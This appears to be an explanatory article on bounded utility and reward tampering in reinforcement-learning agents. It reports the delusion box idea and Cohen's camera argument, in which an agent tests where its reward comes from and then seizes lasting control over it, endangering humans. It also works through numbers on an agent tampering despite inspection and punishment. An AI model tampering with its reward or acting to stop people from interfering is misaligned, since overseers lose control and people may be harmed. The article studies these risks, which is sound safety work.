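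A limit on how bad outcomes can be is harder to accept. An agent that has reached it is indifferent to further suffering, and Beckstead and Thomas doubt that each extra year of a bad life is any less bad than the one before.

A limit on utility also doesn't guarantee a best policy. Suppose an agent earns 1 − 1/n points for stopping at step n, and nothing if it never stops. Its utility stays below 1, but it would always do better to stop one step later. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore requires utility to be continuous in a suitable sense, which in this example would mean that stopping very late is worth about the same as never stopping.

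### Agents that might tamper with their reward

Engineers who train an agent by reinforcement learning choose the scale of its reward, so they can limit how large it gets. Without a limit, an agent that expects to be able to overwrite its reward with any number faces a version of Pascal's mugging. Even if it thinks tampering has only a one-in-a-million chance of success, it can imagine writing a number so large that the expected gain outweighs any fixed punishment.

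A limit removes this incentive, but other incentives may remain. In 2011, Ring and Orseau described a delusion box, which lets an agent change what it observes. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), they argued that a reinforcement-learning agent would use the box because it would then always get the maximum reward of 1 instead of a lower average. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that their arguments are not complete proofs.

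Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a large reward can't show an agent whether what counts is people's satisfaction with the world or only the reward signal itself. Cohen illustrates this in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, with a box that displays how good the world is, from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The number on the box and the number the camera sees explain the agent's rewards equally well until something comes between the box and the camera.

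Cohen's argument relies on five assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and sees the value of finding out more.
3. It doesn't consider the box hypothesis far more plausible than the camera hypothesis from the start.
4. It can test them cheaply, for example by holding a card with a different number in front of the camera.
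5. It is able to gain lasting control over what the camera sees.

The test would show that the reward depends on the camera's reading. The agent would then try to stop anyone from ever interfering with that reading. In an article for The Decoder, the researchers conclude that humans would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind.

The third assumption doesn't hold for every agent. Cohen thinks that, for a chess program, the hypothesis that reward comes from winning is much simpler than one involving a computer on Earth that the program could interfere with. He has also designed an agent that breaks the second assumption. Cohen and colleagues discuss other possible remedies, including agents that imitate people or plan only a short way ahead, and raise concerns about each.

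Cohen expects an agent that is almost sure of maximal reward to keep acting to reduce its chance of failure from one in a million to one in 10 million, even though no enormous payoff is involved. If rewards add up over time, limiting each one doesn't limit the total. An agent that can earn 1 point a step for 10 million steps could still give up 100 points for a one-in-10,000 chance of 10 million points.

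### When only the probabilities differ

A stricter design would have the agent maximize a single reward of either 0 or 1 and count any other number as 0. Writing a huge number into memory would then be useless. The agent would tamper only if it estimated that tampering was more likely than honest work to get the 1.

Suppose an agent correctly believes that honest work succeeds 95% of the time. Tampering succeeds 60% of the time, because people often notice it and shut the agent down, but the agent believes it will succeed 97% of the time.

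| | Honest work | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's estimate | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| True value | 0.95 | 0.60 |

The agent tampers because it expects to gain 0.02, but it loses 0.35 on average. This overestimate of 0.37 comes entirely from overestimating its chance of reaching the reward. An error this large is plausible, because GPT-5.2-Codex overestimated its success at repairing software by about as much. But that was an ordinary task, so the result is weak evidence of how a model would judge its chances of tampering.

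Better security may not deter this agent. If engineers cut the true success rate of tampering from 60% to 10% and the agent still believes it is 97%, it will tamper anyway and lose more. It has only done honest work, so it has seen no attempts at tampering that could correct its belief, and it may not survive its first failure. Raising the success rate of honest work to 98% would change its choice, if it knew about the improvement. If tampering really succeeded 97% of the time, an agent with accurate beliefs would tamper too.

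Punishing tampering could make it less attractive, but inspectors make mistakes. Suppose they catch 36% of tampering agents and wrongly accuse 6% of honest ones, and every agent gets the reward unless it is punished. If the inspectors punish every agent they accuse, honest agents get the reward 94% of the time and tampering agents 64%. To protect honest agents, the inspectors could punish only one in six of the accused, chosen at random. Honest agents would then get the reward 99% of the time, but tampering agents would get it 94% of the time, and an agent that overestimated its chance of tampering successfully by 6 percentage points would choose to tamper.
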